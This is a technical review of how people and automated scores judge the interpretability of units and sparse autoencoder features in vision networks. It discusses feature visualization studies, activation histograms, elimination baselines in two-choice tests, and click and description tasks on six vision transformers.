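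This is good evidence that MACO improves on the older method for units in the output layer, each of which stands for a named class such as peacock or broccoli. The task is easier with these units, because a participant who recognised a peacock in the synthetic image only had to choose the copy that showed more of the peacock. Zimmermann and colleagues had tested units in the middle of a network, which do not stand for named classes. Fel and colleagues also did not test natural reference images, so their study does not show whether MACO images are as helpful as photographs.

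More recent work has shown people MACO images together with photographs instead of comparing the two. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, gave participants a MACO image, nine strongly activating photographs and heatmaps of where the feature was active, then asked them to click where it would be active in a new photograph. Participants always saw all three, so we cannot tell from their scores how much the synthetic image contributed.

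*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) aims to avoid the repeated patterns that appear when a method only maximizes a unit's activation. For a unit inside the network, it collects the 50 image patches that activate the unit most and records the activations they produce in several layers. It then optimizes a new image to produce a similar distribution of activations, giving more weight to those that matter for the unit.

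In an occlusion test with 42 participants and nine units in the network ResNet50, accuracy was 95% with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with a version of the 2017 method. If each participant judged every unit once, VITAL's lead over MACO is eight answers out of 126. Even the older method scored far above the 67% that Zimmermann and colleagues found, so the trials were probably easier. The test had no control group without reference images, so we can't tell how much the images helped.

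Görgün and colleagues did not test natural references either, though that comparison would be especially useful for their method. A VITAL image is partly a summary of the patches that activate the unit most, so its clarity may come from those patches, and an observer might learn just as much by looking at them directly.

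## What the spread of activations shows about a unit

The extreme images used in a two-choice test make up less than 1% of the dataset. A histogram of activations counts how many images in the whole dataset produce each value. It shows how far the activations of the extreme images are from those of ordinary ones, and how quickly activations fall off between them. It contains only numbers, so it cannot show what the unit responds to.

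### Reading the histogram

The centre of the histogram is the unit's activation for a typical image. It reveals little about what the unit responds to, because adding a constant to every activation would move the centre without changing how the images rank. The gap between the highest and lowest activations is also hard to interpret alone, because it depends on the unit's scale. Multiplying the unit's output by ten makes the gap ten times wider, yet dividing the next layer's weights for that unit by ten cancels the change. The gap becomes informative when compared with the standard deviation of the unit's activations. If 50,000 activations followed a normal distribution, the highest would be about four standard deviations above the mean, so an image at ten standard deviations would be exceptional.

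A long upper tail suggests that a few images contain something the unit responds to far more strongly than usual. A long lower tail suggests that something suppresses the unit, as a second feature did for many of the macaque neurons. The shape of a tail does not show how many kinds of image it contains. For example, the GoogLeNet channel that responds to both cats and cars could have a smooth upper tail with images of both mixed together.

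The most activating images can also leave out features that activate the unit less strongly. Borowski and colleagues mention the criticism that images optimized for maximal activation may miss a feature that produces, for example, 70% of the maximum. How far down the ranking such a feature would appear depends on the shape of the tail. In a normal distribution centred on zero, only about 100 of 50,000 images exceed 70% of the maximum, so the feature could still appear among the top 200. If activations were spread evenly between zero and the maximum, 15,000 images would exceed that level, and the feature could easily be absent from the top 200.

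A sparse unit is inactive on most images, so its histogram after the ReLU has a tall spike at zero and a thin tail. Such a unit can't respond strongly to anything common in the dataset, but it may still respond to several rare things. Two separate peaks would suggest that the images fall into two groups, perhaps those with and without some pattern, though a histogram with one peak can also contain two groups.

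### Queries from further down the ranking

The 99th percentile is the activation that 99% of images fall below. Among 50,000 images ranked from highest to lowest activation, the 99th percentile is at about rank 500, the 95th at about rank 2,500, and the 85th at about rank 7,500.

In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues used these percentiles to test whether people could still predict activations when the queries were less extreme. The units came from ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and CLIP ResNet-50, a version trained on 400 million images with text. Only the queries varied; the reference images always came from the extreme ends of the ranking. Because the images came from the ImageNet training set, the actual rank numbers were much higher than they would be among 50,000 images. The last column below shows how far the upper query would lie above the mean if activations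 followed a normal distribution.

| Difficulty | Upper query | Rank among 50,000 | Rank among 1.28 million | Standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | ranks 181–200 | about 8 | 181–200 | 3.6 |
| Medium | 99th percentile | 500 | 12,800 | 2.3 |
| Hard | 95th percentile | 2,500 | 64,000 | 1.6 |
| Very hard | 85th percentile | 7,500 | 192,000 | 1.0 |

The paper gives percentiles only for the upper query. The lower query presumably came from the 1st, 5th or 15th percentile, mirroring the upper one. The researchers say in the appendix that they chose minimally activating images in the same way as maximally activating ones, and the histograms there mark the 5th and 15th percentiles alongside the 95th and 85th. In their later study of 835 models, Zimmermann and colleagues also computed their automated score with queries from the 2nd and 98th percentiles.

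With natural references, people were right in about 80% of the easy trials (83% for ResNet-50). Accuracy fell sharply at the 99th percentile and kept falling at the 95th and 85th. The paper gives the accuracies at these levels only in a plot. With synthetic references, accuracy was already close to 50% at the 99th percentile, and the researchers did not test them at lower percentiles. By mistake, only 63 of the 80 units were the same at every level, but accuracy also fell rapidly for those 63.

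Almost every unit became harder to predict as the query images became less extreme. How much harder had little to do with the unit's score in the easy test, so a unit that nearly everyone understood from the extreme images could become one of the hard ones at the 99th percentile. A unit's interpretability score from the easy test is therefore a poor guide to how well people can predict its activation on less extreme images.

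Between the easy and medium tasks, the upper query moves by one percentile point, from around rank 190 to rank 12,800. Zimmermann and colleagues describe this step as making the task only slightly harder, but under a normal distribution the distance between the two queries shrinks from about 7.2 standard deviations to 4.7. With a long upper tail, it could shrink by much more. Some loss of accuracy is unsurprising, but accuracy with synthetic references falls almost to chance, which is still a poor result for feature visualization.

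### Whether the harder test is fair

The harder test is only fair if the references are relevant to the queries. Suppose the histogram of a unit's activations had a large peak in the middle and a small, separate peak at the top, and the images in the small peak activated the unit for a different reason. The references would all come from the small peak, while a query at the 95th percentile would come from the large one. People would then have to predict the unit's response to the query from images that activate it for a different reason.

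Zimmermann and colleagues plotted histograms of the activations of 15 randomly chosen GoogLeNet units. Each had a single peak and tapered off smoothly. They concluded that the harder queries belonged to the same mode as the easy ones and probably reflected similar behaviour.

This is weaker support than it seems, because the 15 units came from neither of the two networks in the experiment and because averaging over positions tends to smooth a histogram. For example, if a channel's value at each position were either 0 or 10, and the number of positions with a 10 varied smoothly from image to image, the averages could still form a single peak.

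Two groups of images can have activations that overlap enough to form a single peak in the histogram. Suppose that 1% of images contain a pattern that raises a unit's activation by three standard deviations, and that activations within each group follow a normal distribution with the same spread. The histogram then has one peak and a smooth tail. Almost every image around the 190th highest activation of 1.28 million contains the pattern, but only about a quarter do near the 99th percentile and about 2% near the 95th.

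A person who understood this pattern perfectly but knew nothing else about the unit would have to guess whenever neither query contained it. They would score about 63% at the 99th percentile and 51% at the 95th. In this example, a steep drop in accuracy would mean that people's explanation of the extreme images was correct but did not cover the rest of the ranking.

ImageNet's composition makes such cases plausible. Each class makes up about 0.1% of the images, so the top 1% by activation could include all the images from ten classes. If a unit responded to only one class, its matching images in the training set would end at around rank 1,300, long before the medium queries at rank 12,800.

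The experiment therefore shows that extreme references are a poor guide to a unit's activation on ordinary images, but it doesn't show why. People may have formed the wrong idea of what the unit responds to, or they may have correctly identified a pattern that was absent from most of the harder queries. Checking how often the pattern people named appeared in those queries would help distinguish between the two explanations.

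### Sparseness and localization as predictors

Human scores vary widely between units of the same network, so it would be useful to predict them from activations alone. Zimmermann and colleagues tested two ways to do this on the units in their study, and neither worked.

The first hypothesis was that a unit would be easier to understand if its activation was concentrated in one part of the image, because people could more easily see what had caused it. The researchers measured the local contrast in each convolutional channel's grid of activations, averaged over the ImageNet validation images, and compared it with the channel's human score. The rank correlations for the different networks ranged from −0.24 to 0.14, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

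The second idea was that sparse units would be easier to understand because they respond to something specific. The researchers measured sparseness both as the average share of positions in a channel's grid with values of zero or less and as the share of images for which the entire grid was zero or less. Neither measure had a meaningful relationship with the human scores.

One possible reason is that a unit can be sparse without being simple. A channel that responds only to lighthouses and accordions would be inactive on nearly every photograph, but it would confuse a person whose references showed only lighthouses. A channel for blue backgrounds would be active much more often, yet it could be easy to understand. The human scores came from the easy test, so these results do not show whether either property predicts how well people do with less extreme queries.

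Theory gives reasons to expect some link between sparseness and units that represent one thing. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) studied an idealized classifier whose input images depend on a set of hidden variables, such as the amount of some feature. They proved that each unit will represent exactly one variable under certain conditions, including that most values of the variables are small and a few are large, activations cannot be negative, the number of units matches the number of variables, and training favours low total activity. In their simulations, units came to match single variables when the data were sparse and a ReLU kept activations non-negative, but stayed mixed when either condition was missing.

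The theorem does not contradict the failed predictions, because it concerns sparse variables in the data and a whole layer of units at its optimum. It does not imply that the sparser of two units in a real network is easier to understand. It also gives another reason not to draw strong conclusions from a single peak. In the model behind the theorem, the histogram of a unit that represents one variable peaks at zero and declines smoothly, with no separate peak for images in which the feature is strong.

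Localization has been a better predictor in comparisons between whole networks. Colin and colleagues measured how concentrated each sparse autoencoder feature was in its nine most activating images. They used heatmaps from RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image to find out which parts matter, and computed the Hoyer measure for each heatmap:

$$H(x) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \lVert x\rVert_1 / \lVert x\rVert_2}{\sqrt{n}-1}$$

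Here $x$ lists the heatmap's values at its $n$ pixels. $H$ is 0 when all the values are equal and 1 when a single pixel has all the activation. Across six vision transformers, the average of $H$ had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how well people could point to where a feature would be active in a new image, and a correlation of 0.99 with how well their written descriptions matched the images.

These correlations come from six data points and compare networks rather than units within a network. The experiment also differed from the 2023 study in its units, its measure of concentration and its task. It measured concentration only on the most activating images, which are the ones people saw. The 2023 study averaged over the whole validation set, where most images may barely activate the unit. Any of these differences could explain why only one study found a relationship.

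### Explaining five bands of activation

*Network Dissection* takes the highest 0.5% of a unit's activations and finds the labelled concept that overlaps most with them. A later method, Compositional Explanations, allows logical combinations of concepts, such as "street AND NOT car". Both methods ignore lower activations. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) built on *Network Dissection* and sought explanations for the rest of a unit's range.

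The new method works with a channel's values at individual positions instead of averaging them. It takes all the non-zero values across a dataset and uses a clustering algorithm, k-means, to divide them into five bands. For each band, it then searches for the combination of up to three concepts that has the highest intersection over union:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(L) = \frac{\sum_x |M(x) \cap S(x,L)|}{\sum_x |M(x) \cup S(x,L)|}$$

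$M(x)$ is the set of positions in image $x$ where the value falls within the band, and $S(x,L)$ is the set where the description $L$ applies. A score of 1 means the two sets always coincide. The researchers chose five bands because using more mostly repeated the same descriptions and lowered the average score. They also estimated scores in advance to skip weak candidates, which cut the average number of descriptions scored in full from about 40,000 to 129 per unit.

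In the last layer of ResNet18, a small convolutional network, the lowest band had an average score of 0.27 and the highest 0.09. Most descriptions of the lowest band were combinations such as "black OR blue OR grey", which apply to parts of nearly every photograph, and the same few appeared for many different units. The higher score is therefore not good evidence that the method explains weak activations better than strong ones. When La Rosa and colleagues ran the method on untrained networks, it gave every band descriptions of this kind. They concluded that the search returns these descriptions by default when activations follow no particular concept, and called such bands unspecialized.

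The share of unspecialized bands among 128 randomly chosen units depended on whether the layer had a ReLU:

| Network | Band 1 (lowest) | Band 2 | Band 3 | Band 4 | Band 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, with ReLU | 93% | 37% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| DenseNet161, without ReLU | 5% | 60% | 95% | 30% | 5% |

Without a ReLU, the values near zero fall in the middle band, where the descriptions become uninformative. The most negative values are about as specialized as the most positive ones. This supports ranking the minimally activating images before the ReLU.

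In ReLU layers, descriptions above the unspecialized bands tended to become more specific as activations rose, from general concepts such as buildings or sky to more complex objects. One unit responded to streets in increasingly specific settings. Weaker activations often surrounded the object that produced the strongest ones. For units like these, the extreme images show the most specific part of a broader response, so an explanation based on them is too narrow rather than wrong.

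For other units, the bands had little in common. One unit responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks at different activation levels. The researchers judged that about 85% of the 128 units responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their range, compared with 31% in earlier work that considered only the highest activations. Part of this increase comes from the criterion itself, since five descriptions allow more chances for a mismatch than one. The low scores in the upper bands also mean that many descriptions fit only loosely.

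*Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) reports that the mid-range bands affect the network's predictions about as much as the narrow top range does. This is evidence against treating everything below the top 0.5% as noise, although a band that covers many more positions could have the same total effect even if each position mattered less.

Some newer work uses intermediate activations when generating the explanation. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a language model receives captions of image patches, each with an activation from 0 to 10, and describes the sparse autoencoder feature that produced them. For one feature, captions describing sky and a leaf score 6, grass scores 5, and a bird's wing and feathers score 3. The strongest patches alone would not show the language model that feathers also activate the feature, at about half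 the strength of the sky.

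## Comparing networks, and the problem of guessing by elimination

Most of the experiments on feature visualization compared different explanations of one network, GoogLeNet. Researchers can also use the two-choice test to compare networks by keeping the kind of explanation the same, sampling units from each network and measuring how often people choose correctly. Few have done this. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) write in *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models* that there is little work comparing models because the field has put most of its effort into explanation methods. The main two-choice comparison covers nine networks, and a later control experiment casts doubt on small differences between their scores.

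### Nine networks

Zimmermann and colleagues tested in 2023 whether larger networks and larger training sets produce units that are easier to understand. They had two reasons to expect this. Networks trained on more data tend to classify images more as people do, so they might rely on features that people recognise. Larger networks also have more units, which could reduce the need to represent several features with the same unit.

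The nine networks ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters (learned numbers), to ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network with 89 million. ResNet-50, the deeper DenseNet-201 and the wider WideResNet-50 were also convolutional, while ViT-B was a transformer. To test the effect of training data, the researchers added versions of ResNet-50 and ViT-B trained by CLIP's method on 400 million images with text. The last network was a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes to its input.

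For each network, the researchers drew 84 units at random, choosing a layer first and then a unit within it. Later layers of convolutional networks usually have more channels, so those layers would have dominated a sample drawn from all the units at once. With their method, a channel in a layer of 64 is 32 times as likely to be drawn as one in a layer of 2,048. A network's score is therefore closer to an average over its layers than to an average over its units. The researchers left out the very first convolutional layers, whose filters people can inspect directly.

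The researchers used a pilot study to choose the number of units. In it, they and other lab members compared GoogLeNet with the adversarially trained ResNet-50. The two networks' scores differed by ten percentage points, which the researchers judged large enough to matter in practice, so they planned the main study to detect differences of that size. Each unit had ten trials, and three people answered each trial, so about 30 different people judged each unit. Even with that many answers, a single unit's score has a standard error of up to nine percentage points.

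The observers were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk with at least 2,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. Each saw at least five practice trials, 40 real trials and five deliberately easy ones. The researchers rejected anyone who did any of the following:

- needed more than three attempts at the practice trials
- spent less than 15 seconds on the instructions
- missed more than one of the easy trials
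- chose the same position on the screen more than 90% of the time
- finished in less than 135 seconds or took more than 2,500

They kept recruiting until 63 people had passed for each network and type of reference image.

### No benefit from scale

With natural references, scores were close to 80% for all nine networks, and most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant. No network did better than GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest, and both ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B did worse. Interpretability scores had no apparent relationship with the networks' ImageNet accuracy, which ranged from about 60% to 85%, or with how closely their classifications matched people's.

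With synthetic references, more accurate networks tended to have lower scores. This may be partly because earlier researchers had developed the visualization method mainly on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted optimization length and image variety for each unit, but they could not revisit every other setting. With natural references, participants' confident answers were correct more often than their less confident ones for almost all the networks, but with synthetic references this held for two networks at most.

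A unit's depth in the network only weakly predicted its score, except in the two networks trained by CLIP's method, where later layers were clearly easier to interpret. Networks with the same designs but trained only on ImageNet showed much smaller correlations between depth and score. The researchers suggest that very large training sets may make later layers easier to understand and early ones harder. Averaging scores across layers could hide these opposing changes.

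The study is good evidence against a large benefit from scale, but it could easily have missed a difference of three or four points. It also tested only single units. If a larger network represented clear features as combinations of units, its individual units could be just as hard to understand as a smaller network's. Zimmermann and colleagues later used an automated method to compare 835 networks and found that interpretability tended to fall as accuracy rose.

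The researchers published the responses as a dataset, *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). It now contains more than 130,000 responses for 767 units, each with the participant's choice, confidence and reaction time, and the images they saw. About 76,000 responses passed all the quality checks. The rest are included but marked as lower quality, although more than 10,000 of them failed only because the worker had taken part before.

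The dataset is mainly meant to help researchers develop automated scores, because human testing is expensive. The study cost about $12,000 in payments and fees. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units the same way would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000.

### Choosing by elimination

A participant in a two-choice trial can pick the query that resembles the maximal references or reject the one that resembles the minimal references. Both strategies lead to the same answer, so the score can't be used to tell which one the participant used. Colin and colleagues give the example of a trial in which the minimal references clearly show that the unit is not a corn detector, but it is hard to say what the maximal references have in common. Participants can still get the trial right by rejecting the query that fits with the corn.

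To measure how much this strategy helps, the researchers repeated the test on two of the nine networks, replacing the maximal references with images from the middle of each unit's ranking, around rank 25,000 of 50,000. These images carry little information about what the unit responds to. If people needed the maximal references to choose correctly, they should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32, a version of ViT-B that cuts the image into patches of 32 by 32 pixels.

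These baselines may underestimate how much elimination helps in the ordinary test. Participants presumably took the middle-ranking images for real examples of what the unit responds to, so an accidental pattern in those images could have led some of them to choose the wrong query. Such errors would have offset some of the benefit of the minimal references.

Elimination can also draw on real knowledge of a unit. Some units have negative activations for particular kinds of image, and a participant who notices that corn suppresses a unit can use that to predict its activation. But most explanations are meant to show what a unit responds to, and the minimal references let participants answer correctly without knowing this.

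### Whether the ranking reverses

In the nine-network study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the ViT 80%. Colin and colleagues argue that the order reverses when each score is compared with its own baseline, because the ViT is further above its baseline. This is true if we subtract the baseline from the score, but subtraction favours the network with the lower baseline. If people answered every trial correctly for both networks, ResNet-50 would be 40 points above its baseline and the ViT 46.4, so the ViT would appear easier to understand even though the scores were identical.

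The usual correction for guessing avoids this. Suppose that a participant knows the answer from the maximal references in a share $k$ of trials, and in the remaining trials relies on elimination, which succeeds with probability $b$. The expected score $s$ is then

$$s = k + (1-k)\,b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{s-b}{1-b}$$

The last column below applies this formula to the reported figures. It is a calculation from those figures, not a result from the paper.

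| Network | Score | Baseline | Score minus baseline | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 60.0% | 23.0 points | 0.575 |
| ViT-B/32 | 80% | 53.6% | 26.4 points | 0.569 |

The corrected scores are practically tied. A change of one point in ResNet-50's original score would move its corrected score by 0.025, about four times the gap between the two networks. The correction is only approximate, since it assumes that elimination works equally well whether or not the participant understands the maximal references. If elimination works best on the units that people already understand, the same baseline would call for a different correction.

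With the control, therefore, neither ResNet-50 nor the ViT is ahead. ResNet-50's original three-point lead was already uncertain, because the study was designed to detect differences of ten points. More importantly, the two networks' baselines differ by 6.4 points, twice the gap between their scores. Nobody has measured baselines for the other seven networks. A score of 80% becomes a corrected score of 0.60 with a 50% baseline, but 0.50 with a 60% baseline. The nine networks could therefore differ more than their similar scores suggest, and their exact order means little.

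### Pointing to a feature

Colin and colleagues replaced the two-choice test with two tasks that show no minimal images and have no wrong query to reject. Participants in both tasks first see the same explanation, which combines a MACO image with photographs and their heatmaps. They then either click where they think the feature will respond in a new photograph or describe the feature in their own words.

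The researchers also switched from testing individual neurons to sparse autoencoder features from the final layer of six vision transformers. Each autoencoder had ten times as many features as its input had dimensions, giving 3,840 features for the smallest network and 7,680 for each of the others.

The researchers used the same photographs to select features in every network, rather than drawing features at random. They grouped ImageNet's classes into 559 broader categories and took one image from each. For each image, they kept the three features that contributed most to the network's prediction, as estimated by a simple classifier trained on top of the network. After they removed features that were active on most images, between 545 and 1,305 different features remained per network. The scores therefore describe features that matter for classifying ImageNet photographs, whereas Zimmermann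 and colleagues sampled units regardless of the units' effect on the output.

Colin and colleagues spread their budget over many features instead of testing a few thoroughly. In a pilot with 80 neurons of the network DINOv2, the average from random samples of 60 neurons typically stayed within 0.006 of the average for all 80. Testing all 80 neurons with only three trials on one image each gave a larger error, about 0.028. The 0.006 figure understates the error from sampling neurons, because any sample of 60 contains three-quarters of the neurons it is compared with. Testing many features briefly still makes sense for comparing networks, but it makes the score of any individual feature unreliable.

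The score for a click, which the researchers call *localizability*, depends on a RISE heatmap of the new photograph. Let $v$ be the heatmap's value at the click and $p$ the share of pixels with values no higher than $v$. Let $p_\mu$ be the corresponding share for the heatmap's mean value. The score is

$$s(v)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{p}{2p_\mu} & \text{if } p<p_\mu\\[2ex]\dfrac{1}{2}+\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{2(1-p_\mu)} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

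A click on a pixel with the mean value scores 0.5, and a click on the highest value scores 1. For example, if 70% of the pixels are at or below the mean, a click on a pixel that outranks 85% of the pixels scores 0.75, and a click on one that outranks 35% scores 0.25. This scaling is meant to make scores comparable between concentrated and diffuse heatmaps.

The first version of the paper states that random clicks score 0.5 on average, whatever the heatmap looks like. In fact, this holds only when half the pixels lie at or below the mean. A random click has a chance $p_\mu$ of falling in the lower part of the scale, where the average score is 0.25, and otherwise falls in the upper part, where the average is 0.75. Its expected score is therefore

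$$\mathbb{E}[s] = 0.25\,p_\mu + 0.75\,(1-p_\mu) = 0.75 - 0.5\,p_\mu$$

In a concentrated heatmap, a few high values can leave 80% of the pixels below the mean, and random clicks then score only 0.35. Chance performance therefore still varies between features. It is lower for features with concentrated heatmaps, so this variation cannot explain why people did better on networks that have more such features.

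A more serious problem is that people rarely click at random. ImageNet photographs usually have one main object, and the researchers selected features that mattered for classifying it. Someone who clicked on the object without having seen an explanation might score well above 0.5, and this advantage could differ between networks. In the occlusion test, always choosing the copy with the less covered object scored 63%. Colin and colleagues did not test people on the click task without the explanation, so it may have an unmeasured baseline like the one they found in the two-choice test.

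### Describing a feature

In the second task, participants wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5. The researchers wanted several descriptions of each feature, so they tested only about 300 features per network, chosen to cover the full range of localizability scores. They call the property this task measures *semanticity* and score it in two ways.

*Plausibility* measures how well a description fits the images. For each of the nine strongest photographs, the researchers cropped a 96-by-96-pixel square around the peak of the heatmap. They used CLIP to turn the squares and the description into vectors, then averaged the cosine similarity between the description and each square. Cropping favors descriptions more specific than the object's name. In one example, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" both had a similarity of 0.312 with the whole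 image, but with the crop, "stingray" scored 0.261 and "stingray's bulging eyes" scored 0.290.

 

*Agreement* uses a language model's vectors to measure how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are. It does not depend on images, but people can agree on a wrong description. A description can also score well on plausibility by fitting the crops without naming what the feature responds to. If the crops show dogs' fur, "dog" will fit them reasonably well even if the feature also responds to fur coats. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that the plausibility score is only a proxy, since most of the networks they tested cannot process text and so cannot be used to check a description directly.

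CLIP was also one of the six networks under test, so using it for scoring could have favoured its own features. The researchers therefore repeated the scoring with six other models. In every case, the supervised ViT-B scored higher than the other networks of its size and SigLIP scored lowest. CLIP's position was less stable, and it fell behind both DINO networks when BLIP was the scoring model.

### Results for six vision transformers

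Two of the networks, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, learned from labelled images. The other four are foundation models, which are general-purpose networks that learned from large datasets without class labels. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with text. All four are about the size of ViT-B.

The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 participants. The table gives each network's median localizability, as a percentage, and median plausibility. The HSIC column shows scores for the same clicks under a different heatmap method. The last two columns come from *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* by Colin, Oliver and Serre. Broad similarity is the share of trials in which a network's choice of the odd one out among three objects matches people's choice.

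| Network | Localizability (RISE) | Localizability (HSIC) | Plausibility | Confidence (1–5) | ImageNet accuracy | Broad similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.273 | 3.61 | 78.9% | 50.6% |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.274 | 3.43 | 78.2% | 47.5% |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.266 | 3.51 | 78.2% | 50.7% |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.260 | 3.41 | 83.9% | 43.3% |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.253 | 3.38 | 80.0% | 40.8% |
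| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.259 | 3.68 | 84.0% | 41.9% |

Colin and colleagues conclude that foundation models are less interpretable than supervised networks of the same size. ViT-B clearly leads in localizability with the RISE heatmaps, but it is the only supervised network of that size in the study, so its lead could come from supervised training or from something else about this ViT-B. ViT-S is less than a point ahead of CLIP and DINOv3.

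The plausibility scores are close together, but their range is also narrow. Descriptions paired with images from a different feature average about 0.19, and the networks score between 0.063 and 0.084 above that. Confidence is a poor substitute for either score, because people were most confident about DINOv2's features even though they located them least accurately.

The results also depend on the autoencoders. When the researchers trained a second autoencoder for each network from a different random start, between 50% and 84% of the original features had a close match in the new set. Counting only those features changed the networks' localizability by at most 3.3 points, and both supervised networks still scored higher than all four foundation models.

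Differences in reconstruction quality are harder to dismiss. The autoencoders reproduced about 71% of the variance in the supervised networks' activations, compared with 73% for CLIP and 80% to 90% for the other three. The features that people saw may therefore leave out more of what the supervised networks compute, and the missing part could be the hardest to understand. Colin and colleagues reply that ViT-S and ViT-B have almost the same reconstruction quality but differ by 5.7 points in localizability. Reconstruction quality therefore doesn't explain the whole gap, but it could still explain part of it.

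Networks that did well on one task tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.84 between localizability and plausibility. The researchers take this as a sign that both tasks measure a stable property of the networks. However, the tasks are not fully independent, because participants saw the same explanations in both, and the researchers used RISE both to score clicks and to place crops. Other measures of sparse autoencoder features agree less well. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* reports that standard metrics correlate neither with one another nor with an automated score validated in a user study.

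### Heatmaps as the answer key

In the two-choice test, the correct answer comes directly from the unit's activations. The click task lacks this advantage because its correct answer depends on how a heatmap method hides parts of the image and how the researchers smooth the result.

RISE estimates which parts of the image affect a feature's activation, which is closer to what an explanation should identify than where the feature is active. The activation at each patch, which the autoencoder provides, would be a simpler answer key. But a transformer's attention layers move information between patches, so a feature can be active in one place because of something elsewhere. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) describes features whose most active patches are scattered across the image and give little idea of what the feature means.

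Colin and colleagues compared RISE with HSIC, which also works by disturbing parts of the image, to check how much the choice of method matters. A participant who always clicked on the peak of the HSIC heatmap would get a median score between 0.89 and 0.95 against RISE, depending on the network, so the two methods mostly place a feature's strongest evidence in the same location.

Scoring the real clicks with HSIC instead of RISE leaves ViT-B first and DINOv2 and SigLIP last, but it shrinks ViT-B's lead over the best foundation model from 6.3 points to 1.4 and puts ViT-S behind both CLIP and DINOv3. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.71, which is not significant for six networks. The researchers conclude that the main pattern does not depend on RISE. This conclusion is reasonable for the low scores of DINOv2 and SigLIP, but not for the general advantage of supervised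 networks.

The task also assumes that a feature has a location in the image. A feature that responds to blurred photographs or indoor scenes could be easy to understand and describe, but a participant would have no particular place to click.

### Locality and broad similarity

Colin and colleagues looked for properties that could explain the differences between networks. The strongest candidate was locality, or how concentrated a feature's heatmaps are. It had correlations of 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with plausibility, and 0.82 with agreement.

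Part of this relationship may come from how locality and localizability were measured. Both were computed from RISE heatmaps, and a small crop suits a feature that responds to a small area. The correlation with agreement is better evidence, because the agreement score isn't computed from heatmaps. But participants saw heatmaps before writing their descriptions, and a concentrated heatmap may have directed them all to the same object.

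The second candidate was broad similarity. Networks that grouped objects as people do, such as putting two animals together rather than an animal and a plant, tended to have higher localizability (0.84) and plausibility (0.85). Matching people's judgments of fine visual differences, such as those between two similar butterflies, had no significant relationship with either score. The researchers suggest that people understand features better when a network uses the same general categories as they do.

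Correlations over six networks should be treated with caution. The paper labels its figures of 0.84 and 0.91 as rank correlations, but six networks without ties cannot produce either value. The nearest possible values are 0.83, 0.89 and 0.94. The figures appear to be ordinary correlations, and Colin and colleagues report the same 0.84 as an ordinary correlation in their shorter paper. The rank correlation between localizability and broad similarity, calculated from the table above, is 0.77, which is not significant. It drops to 0.60 if CLIP and DINOv3, which are 0.1 points apart in localizability, swap ranks.

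Much of the ordinary correlation comes from DINOv2 and SigLIP, which have low values on both measures. Among the other four networks, it is only about 0.5. The researchers also tested around ten properties against three scores, so a few results just below the 5% significance level could be due to chance. Localizability has a correlation of about −0.76, calculated from their figures, with the autoencoders' reconstruction quality, which they did not propose as an explanation.

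The same caution applies to the claim that interpretability is unrelated to performance. Localizability had a correlation of −0.48 with ImageNet accuracy, and plausibility had a correlation of −0.77 with performance on a test of dividing images into labelled regions. Neither was significant, but with six networks an ordinary correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in size to reach significance. The study could easily have missed a real tendency for more capable networks to be harder to understand.

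Changing a network and testing it again gives stronger evidence than comparing different networks. In *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) tested a version of DINOv2 that other researchers had trained further on human judgments of fine visual similarity. Its localizability was 86.8, up from 71.2 for the original, and its ImageNet accuracy was 77%, down from 84%.

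This result is surprising if broad similarity is what matters, because the extra training used the fine-grained judgments that had no significant relationship with interpretability across the six networks. It fits better with locality, since the retrained network's features responded to smaller areas and depended less on the rest of the scene, although their synthetic images were less rich in detail. But the experiment did not vary locality alone, so it cannot show that locality caused the improvement. A test in which people point to a feature will also tend to favour features confined to one place.

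## Replacing the human observer with image similarity

Participants in a two-choice trial mostly answer by comparing pictures, and a program that measures how similar two images look can do the same. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) proposed an automated measure of how interpretable a unit is and validated it against a large set of human judgments. In 2024, Zimmermann and colleagues turned the two-choice test into a formula, the *machine interpretability score* (MIS), and applied it to more than 70 million units.

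### From similarities to a score

A machine trial has the same parts as a human one: nine maximal references $E^+$, nine minimal references $E^-$, a maximal query $q^+$ and a minimal query $q^-$. The calculation starts with DreamSim, a measure of how alike two images look. DreamSim passes each image through several vision networks to get a vector, and the similarity $f$ of two images is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Its developers fine-tuned networks pretrained with methods such as CLIP's to match people's judgments of image similarity.

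The similarity of a query to a set of references is the mean over the nine images:

$$s(q,E)=\frac{1}{9}\sum_{e\in E} f(q,e)$$

For each query, the program then subtracts the similarity to the minimal references from the similarity to the maximal ones:

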